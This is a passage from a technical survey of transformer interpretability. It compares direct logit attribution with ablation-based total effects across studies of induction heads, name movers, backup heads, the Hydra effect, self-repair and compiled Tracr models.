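Elhage and colleagues call this composition. If an earlier head has added a vector h to the residual stream at some position, a later head's query, key and value matrices act on h along with everything else there. Let x_i be the stream at the current position and x_j the stream at a position the later head can read. If we ignore normalisation, h has these effects:

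```
h added at i, through the query:   score for position j changes by  h · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d_h
h added at j, through the key:     score for position j changes by  x_i · W_QK · hᵀ / √d_h
h added at j, through the value:   later head's output changes by   a_ij · h · W_OV
```

The last line holds the attention weight a_ij fixed. The three cases are usually called Q-, K- and V-composition. The post *formalizing composition* points out that if the outputs of heads didn't affect heads in later layers, a model made only of attention layers would be equivalent to a single layer containing all its heads. Real models don't seem to behave like a single layer.

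The unembedding doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so h can be at right angles to the direction that separates "Mary" from "John" and still move a later head's attention from one name to the other.

The model predicts the next token from the final residual stream at the last position only, so a head's output at any earlier position has zero direct effect on that prediction. That output can affect the prediction only if a later head carries its information forward or attends differently because of it.

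Elhage and colleagues also show how to look for such connections in the weights. Multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives "virtual weights", which describe how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. These weights show which connections the model could use, but not which ones matter for a particular sentence.

### Induction: copying what came next last time

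Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again, and that each name is a single token. Two heads can work together to predict "Lovelace":

1. At the position of "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a vector that means "preceded by Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, forms a query that matches keys containing "preceded by Ada". It therefore attends to "Lovelace".
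3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Lovelace".

Much can depend on the previous-token head, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the induction head can read ten positions. Before the softmax, the previous-token head's vector raises the score of "Lovelace" from 0 to 5, and the other nine positions score 0. The induction head would add 4 to the logit of "Lovelace" if it attended only to that position, and its output from the other positions doesn't affect that logit.

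```
with the previous-token head:      weight = e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 0.94     0.94 × 4 = 3.8
without the previous-token head:   weight = 1 / 10 = 0.10            0.10 × 4 = 0.4
```

The previous-token head has a total effect of 3.4 but a direct effect of zero, so direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns the pair's whole contribution of 3.8 to the induction head. Zeroing the induction head would lower the logit by 3.8, so the two heads' total effects sum to 7.2, almost twice what the pair contributes. Total effects can count the same contribution once for every head in a chain, whereas DLA values add up to the logit.

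A single layer of heads can't do this, because the key at "Lovelace" would contain no information about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

Wang and colleagues found heads of both kinds in GPT-2 small. They tested the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it can't use grammar or meaning to guess the next token. Two heads attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raised that token's logit. By path patching into these heads' keys, the researchers then identified two previous-token heads that the first two relied on. They didn't confirm the mechanism by analysing the weights.

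### Heads that tell the name movers where to look

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the model needs information that directs them to "Mary". Wang and colleagues expected this information to arrive through the name movers' queries, because the values seemed only to copy names and "Mary" appears too early for its key to contain much about the rest of the sentence.

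Wang and colleagues tested this with path patching, this time sending each earlier head's changed output only into the name movers' queries. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) lowered the logit difference significantly. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, "John".

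The S-inhibition heads matter to the prediction because they change what the name movers copy. None of them was among the few heads with a large direct effect on the logits, although they write at the last position and so could affect the logits directly.

They pass on both the repeated name itself and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two using altered sentences in which only some of this information was correct. Position mattered more, and together the two accounted for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

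However, the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and not to the first, so earlier heads must have left information about the first "John" at the position of the second. Wang and colleagues found two types of head that could do this. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that indicated a different position produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position produced less than 8%.

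This circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the duplicate-token and induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. All the heads before the S-inhibition heads write at positions before the final one, so their DLA for the final prediction is exactly zero.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should make its predictions worse. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of "John". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect, so the added length wasn't the cause. The result supports the general account, but it doesn't test each head's role. The S-inhibition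 heads also attended to the second "Mary", a case the original analysis didn't cover.

### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a much larger model. They used MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 exam-style multiple-choice questions, and chose six topics on which Chinchilla did especially well. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be A, B, C or D.

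To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model must find the right answer and then its label. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% when it chose among the answer texts, but only 26% with letters, where guessing gives 25%. The full model scored 68% with letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the model gets from the right text to the right letter. They left for later work the question of what knowledge it needs to find the right text.

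They measured each component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit, relative to the average of the four letters, over 128 prompts. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. They left out components with a negative average effect, so this isn't 80% of the net effect.

Replacing the outputs of all 45 components on one prompt with their outputs from a second prompt, which had a different correct letter, recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second prompt's answer. This doesn't show that the other components are unimportant, because the inserted outputs already included whatever earlier heads had contributed to them on the second prompt.

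Lieberum and colleagues then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components by inserting their outputs one at a time and recomputing everything that came after. Direct and total effects matched only loosely.

The biggest exception was head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18), whose total effect was far larger than its direct effect. The explanation starts with the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the label of the right answer and copy that letter. Each label comes before its answer text, so the position of "C" can't hold information about the text of answer C, and the letter heads must locate the right label some other way.

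A head can affect the prediction indirectly by changing what later heads do. For example, L24 H18 attends from the last position to the text of the correct answer, and its output enters the letter heads' queries. Most of its influence on the prediction comes from changing where those heads attend. In an appendix they describe as preliminary, Lieberum and colleagues report other heads that do the same, and they call the group "content gatherers".

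The queries and keys of the letter head with the largest direct effect fit this account. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four distinct clusters, and the query usually pointed towards the cluster for the correct letter. The queries were less clearly separated than the keys, which Lieberum and colleagues suggest reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. But the account may be incomplete, because a label can hold information about the answers before it, and at least one head may use that information.

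The two components with the largest direct effects showed the opposite mismatch, with much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later components may lower a letter's logit when it gets too high, but didn't test this. They also listed as possible causes the frozen normalisation scale and side effects of mixing two prompts.

The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the two measures use different reference points. Suppose a component always adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct letter. Its direct effect is 0.75, because the measure subtracts its average contribution to the four letters, 0.25. If its output from a prompt where C is correct replaces its output on a prompt where A is correct, its contribution to C rises from −0.25 to 0.75. If later components didn't respond, its total effect would be 1.0, a third larger than its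 direct effect.

Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for the 45 components with the largest direct effects, including L24 H18. They would have left out any head that worked entirely through later heads, so we can't tell from their study how common such heads are.

### Heads with zero DLA in Gemma

Language models sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the source of these errors in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models calculated determinants of 4×4 matrices and solved integrals using integration by parts.

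They gave each model its own worked solution up to the wrong sign, and measured how far the logit of the sign it wrote was above the logit of the other sign. They then measured attention heads' DLA on this lead, removed individual heads' outputs at that position, and recomputed the lead. If a head acted only directly, zeroing it would change the lead by the same amount as its DLA, with the opposite sign. These are the heads for which the paper gives both figures:

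| Model and task | Head | Average DLA | Change in the wrong sign's lead without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | L60 H4 | −0.01 | +1.36 |
| Phi-4, determinants | L36 H33 | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a second run |
| Phi-4, integration | L36 H33 | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a second run |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integration | L38 H7 | +0.87 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | L77 H44 | +0.36 | −0.17 |

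For Gemma and Phi-4, both measures come from the same problems. For Mistral and Qwen, the last column comes from a new set of problems, and the Qwen test replaced the head's output with an average instead of zero.

Gemma's head L60 H4 had almost no DLA, but zeroing it increased the wrong sign's lead by 1.36 logits, so the head normally helped to reduce that lead. Zeroing L60 H5 reduced the lead by 1.01 logits. The changes were smaller on new integration problems (+0.51 and −0.45) and smaller still on new determinant problems (+0.13 and −0.16).

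On the new integration problems, zeroing any one of the tested heads never changed which sign Gemma preferred. Zeroing all the heads that Agarwal and colleagues had classed as supporting the wrong sign reversed the preference in 5 of 73 cases.

In the other models, single heads made little difference, whatever their DLA. None of the 12 heads tested in Llama-3.3-70B changed the lead by more than 0.09 logits on determinants. In Qwen, even zeroing all the heads in layer 77 corrected none of the 147 new determinant errors. In Phi-4, L36 H33 had a higher DLA than any MLP layer, but the prediction barely depended on it. The two Phi-4 runs did not agree closely, even though both replayed the same fixed text, so the small effects from the original run may not be real.

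The wrong sign came mainly from late MLP layers. In every model and task, 70–100% of the errors with a clear final preference had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network. But finding where a model makes a decision doesn't guarantee that intervening there will change it. The same intervention on these layers reversed 93% of new wrong minus signs in Llama on integration, but only about 4% in Phi-4 on either task.

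### Is Gemma's zero real?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Gemma's late heads act only through later MLPs. This is plausible for L60 H4, because the MLP in layer 60 comes right after it and is one of the two layers they identified as Gemma's main sources of the sign. But a DLA near zero could also result from how they calculated it.

If Gemma 3 normalises its attention output again before adding it to the residual stream, as Gemma 2 does, DLA has to include that step. The paper's formula doesn't show this step. If the raw outputs are small and normalisation makes them 100 times larger, a head with a raw score of 0.004 would be reported as 0.00 after rounding, although its real contribution would be 0.4.

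The learned gains can change a score of zero, which rescaling alone can't do. Suppose a head's raw output is (1, 1) and the direction that separates the signs is (1, −1). The raw score is 1 − 1 = 0. With gains of 2 and 1, the output becomes (2, 1) and the score becomes 2 − 1 = 1.

Agarwal and colleagues checked that the heads' scores in each layer add up to the score for the layer's attention as a whole. The sum would also be correct if they had taken both scores before the extra normalisation, so this check doesn't rule that out.

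Averaging could also produce a zero. In both sets of problems used to calculate Gemma's DLA, the model had wrongly written minus in exactly half the cases (46 of 92 and 35 of 70). A head that always favoured minus by 0.5 logits would score +0.5 on those cases and −0.5 on the rest, for an average of zero. This could explain one head's score, but Agarwal and colleagues describe the scores across Gemma's whole ranking of heads as near zero. It's unlikely that every head's scores would cancel out this way, whereas a missing rescaling step would shrink them all.

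Extra normalisation would complicate the ablation result too, because removing one head would rescale the outputs of the other heads in its layer and could change the lead even if no later component responded. Measuring what the attention layer adds to the residual stream after any extra normalisation, separately for wrong plus and wrong minus signs, could show whether the zero is real.

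## What does a direct effect mean when other components cancel or replace it?

A head can have a large direct effect even though removing it barely changes the prediction. Sometimes later components erase the head's output before it reaches the unembedding. In other cases the output reaches the unembedding, but other components supply something similar when the head is removed.

### Later heads can erase a write

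Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might free up space in the residual stream by clearing information that only earlier layers need. In 2023, researchers found an example of this in gelu-4l, a small four-layer language model.

Head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2) writes a vector b to the stream at each position. The researchers tracked how much of it remained at later points by calculating a projection ratio:

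```
projection ratio = (stream · b) / (b · b)
```

The ratio was about 1 from just after L0H2 wrote its vector until the end of layer 1, then fell to about 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those heads wrote partly in the opposite direction to b. Their projection ratios had a median sum of −0.903, so together they removed about 90% of the vector.

To test whether the six heads would write in that direction regardless of L0H2's output, the researchers subtracted that output from the input to the layer-2 heads' values and left their attention patterns unchanged. Most of the erasure stopped, so these heads were responding to L0H2's vector.

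The researchers then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution (DLA) would make L0H2 look important, choosing four tokens and writing a prompt for each that led the model to predict it. For "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction was "State", 1.89 logits ahead of "University". L0H2 had a significant DLA on all four prompts, but its DLA hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text of the same length. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with the highest DLA on these prompts. L0H2 therefore wasn't using the word "Michigan" to predict "State". It may mostly write information about position in the text.

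DLA counts a constant contribution like this one, whereas path patching from unrelated text would leave most of it out. The erasure is a separate problem because it removes most of the contribution, constant or not, before the model calculates the logits.

DLA's arithmetic is still correct in these cases. Suppose L0H2 contributes 1.0 to a logit and the six later heads together contribute −0.9 by removing its vector. All seven scores are correct, and they add up to 0.1. If a researcher deleted L0H2's vector from the final stream and held the six heads at their original outputs, the logit would fall by 1.0. But it would be misleading to read the 1.0 alone as L0H2's influence on the prediction, or the −0.9 alone as evidence that the six heads suppress the token.

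Cancellation like this is hard to spot from the scores of whole heads. Across about 30,000 positions in ordinary text, the correlation between L0H2's DLA and the combined DLA of the six heads was only −0.159. The six heads also have other functions, so their scores vary for reasons unrelated to L0H2. When the researchers kept only the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2's vector, the correlation was −0.716. Neither correlation measures the share of L0H2's write that the six heads cancel, because two quantities can be perfectly correlated even if one is ten times as large as the other. The projection ratios are better evidence of that share.

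### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found a different kind of compensation in their work on indirect object identification. When they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to lose most of its preference for "Mary".

They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now directly raised "Mary" relative to "John". They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly attended to the first "John" and copied it, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. The group's name therefore fits their behavior after the ablation better than before it.

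*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head, 10.6, puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model but contributes only +0.07 to the logit difference. With the name movers removed, its contribution rises to +0.21. Attention in the intact model was a good guide to which heads were backups, since a randomly chosen documented backup head would score higher on this measure than a randomly chosen control head about 96% of the time. In this case, the attention pattern shows a potential role that is mostly not visible in the head's direct effect.

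The logit difference holds up partly because backup heads make new contributions, and partly because heads 10.7 and 11.10, which suppress names the model is about to copy, suppress "Mary" less once the name movers stop predicting it.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured all the direct effects again.

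McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to lower the top prediction's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since ablation would remove the layer's output and might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed much more to the prediction. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top prediction's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

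McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. For attention layers in the middle of the network, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Its size was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. That figure describes how well the line fits, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If later layers always restored exactly half, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

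Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, although it could still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but didn't test, that training updates might occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

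### Self-repair in individual heads

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, mostly from the Pile, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and we replace its output with one that contributes nothing. The head's direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has offset 60% of the loss.

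Self-repair is the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect, so it equals the indirect effect. It can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.8 in the same example, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head.

Experiments found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers, but it was usually partial. On average, ablating a repaired head still caused a small, noticeable change in the logit. Some of the repair came from the change in the final normalisation scale.

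The amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was ablated. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects on some tokens, but these were not clearly related to the change in the logit after ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar noise with whole layers. Smaller ablations did not give the cleaner results that Rushing and Nanda had hoped for. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that, say, 70% of every head's effect gets repaired.

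### Is something stepping in, or holding back less?

McGrath and colleagues used two simple models to show how a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. In the following version, a head contributes 1 to a logit and one later component responds to it:

| | Head's contribution | Later component, head intact | Later component, head removed | Logit, head intact | Logit, head removed |
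|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the head has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 1. The rows differ in what the later component contributes while the head is still in place. As a result, an erased head adds nothing to the final logit, whereas a head with a backup supplies all of it.

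Rushing and Nanda found many neurons in late MLPs that behave like partial versions of the erasing component. They ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which the final MLP layer did the most repair. On most of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total effect would have hidden these neurons.

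A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the repair. The final MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens where head L30H8 had its highest direct effects, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons differed between texts, though. For head L10H11, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out, so a short list of strong neurons doesn't fully describe the response.

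Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a release of opposition that was already present. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons' activations to various points between the value on a true statement and the value on a matching false one. At each point, they measured how much a later neuron or other small unit contributed to the right verdict. They describe the results with a straight line:

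```
contribution of the later unit = own + γ × λ

λ =  1:   the main neurons have their normal values
λ =  0:   they are midway between the "true" and "false" values
λ = −1:   they have the values from the opposite statement
```

A unit with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.4 in the intact model and 0.1 when the main neurons carry no information about the verdict. Between those two settings, its contribution changes in proportion to the change in the main neurons' signal, so someone who tested only the two settings might mistakenly think that the unit had switched on.

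Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 units with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes, so they weakened along with the main neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the names task followed the same kind of line, all with negative slopes.

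These results are good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is always a release of opposition, because a unit can have a negative slope and still support the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.6, for example, would have a slope of −0.14 if its contribution rose in a straight line from 0.07 to 0.21 as the name movers' signal weakened to nothing, even though it favoured "Mary" throughout. That looks more like a weak backup becoming stronger than a release of opposition. Ahmad and colleagues also tested mainly one task and chose units whose weights already favoured or suppressed words related to truth or falsity, so their 52 to 16 split may not hold for other components.

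*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found both kinds of response. As the contribution of the surviving retrieval heads fell, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened, almost disappearing by the tenth removal.

A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place but removed their outputs from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads' contributions, which had risen after full ablation, now stayed about the same or fell slightly. The earlier rise therefore wasn't simply a response to missing those outputs in their own inputs, and other components may have passed on some sign of the ablation. The copy-suppression heads did respond when the outputs were removed only from the selected heads' inputs.

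### Compensation inside the softmax

A head can also compensate for changes in its own attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value and ignores a third:

```
normal:                      0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
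first score removed:         0   × 1 + 1   × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
first two scores removed:    0   × 1 + 0   × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
```

Removing one score leaves the output and the head's own DLA unchanged, because the softmax moves its weight to the other position with the same value. This hides the importance of earlier components that help determine where the head attends. If an earlier head raises only the first score, ablating it appears to do nothing.

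The same problem affects methods that use gradients. Let s_j be the attention weight on position j, and let g_j be how much the output would change per unit of that weight. The gradient for the attention score of position j, before the softmax, is

```
s_j × Σ_k s_k × (g_j − g_k)
```

If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences are zero and the gradient is close to zero, even though the head needs at least one of those positions.

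Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. GIM changes the gradient calculation in three ways. It uses a flatter softmax, so that positions with low weights and different values count for more, and it freezes the normalisation scales. It also corrects double counting where a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360, so GIM halves it.

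GIM was tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks including names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On a measure of how well the selected parts perform the task on their own, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every task. On a second measure, of how closely the selected parts match the full model's performance, GIM was about as good as that method.

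A score above 1 on the first measure means the selected components did better than the whole model. A method can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the heads that suppress "Mary". Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that GIM describes the intact model more accurately.

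GIM's results are also weak evidence of how much attention self-repair matters, because the softmax change often contributed the least. Edin and colleagues tested each change on the related task of ranking a prompt's words by importance. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, one measure of the ranking's quality was 0.59 with all three changes. It fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. On one fact-checking test with a small Qwen model, the ranking scored higher without the softmax change.

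Edin and colleagues found more direct evidence of the effect. They searched for sets of positions with substantial weights and similar values of g, and found them in every input. When they removed the two largest scores in such a set together, the output changed more than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. But the formula predicts compensation in these cases, so the result doesn't measure how often compensation misleads researchers about a head's importance.

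### Is a fully repaired head unimportant?

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if it had a high direct effect but the model repaired its loss completely. The head is unimportant to someone deciding which heads to delete to make a model smaller, since the predictions stay the same without it. Someone trying to remove a behaviour would also gain little by ablating it. For example, ablating the three name movers is a poor way to stop GPT-2 small from choosing "Mary".

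But in the intact model, the name movers supply much of the direct effect in favour of "Mary", and the backup heads compensate only once the name movers are removed. It would therefore be odd to conclude that the name movers play no part in choosing "Mary".

Edin and colleagues compare compensation to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. If one soldier had not fired, the prisoner would still have died, so each soldier seems innocent when considered separately. We see their responsibility only when we imagine that neither fired. By the same reasoning, researchers should ablate a head together with the components that could replace it.

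The two-soldier example fits the softmax case well, because either of two positions is enough to produce the same output, but it fits logits less well. If two heads each add 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and no other component responds to the removal, removing either head lowers the logit by 1.0. The heads resemble the two soldiers only when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the model still prefers "Mary".

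A backup head is like a soldier ordered to fire only if the first soldier doesn't. If the first soldier fires, we would normally say that he killed the prisoner, even though the prisoner would have died anyway. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular outcome, could help to assign responsibility in such cases. On this view, a head with a full backup is important in a run where its write reached the output, even though removing that head alone would not have changed the output.

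The case is different when later heads erase all of the vector that a head writes. The vector then adds nothing to the final logits, so its DLA is a poor reason to call the head important. The head could still matter if components in between used the vector before the later heads erased it.

Most real cases are probably mixtures of cancellation and replacement, so one head's direct and total effects aren't enough to separate the two. A researcher can check whether later components oppose the head in the intact model, and then ablate groups of heads together. Edin and colleagues add that when a change to the model would affect only one of two redundant components, that component's individual effect predicts the result better than the joint effect does.

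Joint ablation is hard to do thoroughly because there are so many possible groups of heads. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head account of the names task, which includes the backup heads, was complete. They removed the same heads from the full model and from a version containing only those 26 heads. The two versions behaved similarly when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two versions' logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their account was therefore still missing some of what the full model could fall back on.

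### Does ablation create the repair it measures?

A more basic objection is that no text would ever produce the internal state of an ablated model. Rushing and Nanda point out that models were never trained on such states, so they may behave erratically in them. They first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, but then found that some of it was only a side effect of normalisation, and the rest might be a side effect too. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled for a related reason, since protecting against damage that never happens in normal use seems to waste parameters.

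Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how much an ordinary ablation can distort a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the information about the verdict. Setting it to 0 instead gives λ = −3 on the true statement, a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one a real false statement produces, and λ = 3 on the false statement, which exaggerates the correct signal. A later component that responds to zero ablation could therefore be reacting to a strong misleading signal rather than a missing one.

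Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation scale, patching only selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation. These precautions reduce the problem, but outputs taken from other texts can still combine into states that no single text would produce. This objection applies to any conclusion about what the model would do without the head, but not to a DLA score, which involves no ablation.

Ablation may still be accurate enough to find which heads matter. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones researchers identify. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.05 and no other influence. If later components repair 70% of each effect, ablation produces drops of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.015, and the heads rank in the same order.

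The argument fails if the model repairs some heads much more completely than others. If it repaired 95% of the loss from the first head and none from the second, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the first head would look weaker even though it is the strongest. Rushing and Nanda accept that nearly complete repair can happen on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can cause borderline heads to be misclassified. The names task uses such a narrow set. Ablating the name movers there causes only a 5% loss, so anyone who ranked groups of heads by ablation alone could easily leave out the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer.

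## Does a head keep the function it was named for?

Researchers usually name a head after studying it on one kind of text. The name may not fit other text, or even another position in the same sentence. Heads that people designed or trained for a specific function are a useful starting point, because their intended function is known.

### Heads compiled from a program

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions roughly match the parts of a transformer. A "select" instruction chooses which positions to read and becomes a head's QK circuit. An "aggregate" instruction averages a variable over those positions and becomes the OV circuit. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

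One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and a head then averages the marks. At the end of "xacx", the head puts a quarter of its attention on each token and writes 0.5. Its attention pattern doesn't distinguish "x" from other tokens, but only the two "x" positions contribute to the result. The head writes straight into the output variable, so its direct effect accounts for the whole answer.

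Another program sorts a list of numbers. The first head and the MLP after it compute where each number belongs, and a second head moves the numbers there. The first head writes only to dimensions that the output doesn't read, so it has no direct effect on the output, although the second head depends on it.

People wrote the weights of a compiled model, so the functions of its heads are known. But Lindner and colleagues found that even a little training can change how such a model works. They compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix, which the model applied whenever it read from or wrote to the stream. They kept all other weights fixed and penalised any departure from the original layers' outputs.

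The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original model used a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The heads probably still do broadly the same jobs, but the program no longer describes exactly what they write. The comparison covers whole layers, so it doesn't show how much each head contributes after compression.

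### A head trained to find grammatical parents

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, trained a transformer to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They also trained one of its heads to attend from each word to its grammatical parent, the word it depends on, as from "sloth" to "saw" in their example. This extra training shaped the head's queries and keys, but only the model's other tasks trained its values. The assigned function therefore specifies which word the head attends to, but not what the head outputs.

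On newspaper text, the trained head gave the most attention to the correct parent for 94.92% of words. But the model's F1 score on the main task was 83.61, compared with 83.72 for a similar model without the trained head.

When Strubell and colleagues then replaced the head's attention with the output of a more accurate grammatical parser, without retraining the model, the F1 score rose to 84.99. On a separate development set, using the correct parents raised F1 from 82.24 to 86.81. So later layers use the information the head takes from the parent. These gains are total effects of better attention, so they don't measure how much the head normally contributes.

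The training method may partly explain why the head's own attention didn't improve the score. During training, later layers always received the head's output with its attention set to the correct parents. In normal use, the head sometimes chose the wrong ones. The sentence-level results are mixed:

| Whose parse of the whole sentence was correct | Share of sentences | F1 without the trained head | F1 with the trained head |
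|---|---|---|---|
| Both the head's and the separate parser's | 26% | 79.29 | 79.51 |
| Only the head's | 4% | 75.97 | 79.69 |
| Only the separate parser's | 12% | 75.14 | 74.33 |
| Neither | 56% | 75.08 | 75.00 |

The trained head made a large difference only in the smallest group. In the largest group with a correct parse, the ordinary model did almost as well, perhaps because it had learned to find the same information in other ways. The ordinary model was trained separately, so this comparison isn't an ablation of the head.

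### Familiar heads in unfamiliar roles

One task may reveal only part of what a head does. On the names task, the induction heads in GPT-2 small attend from the second "John" to "went", as their name suggests. The model doesn't need the word "went" to complete the sentence, but it uses the heads' output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate where the name first appeared.

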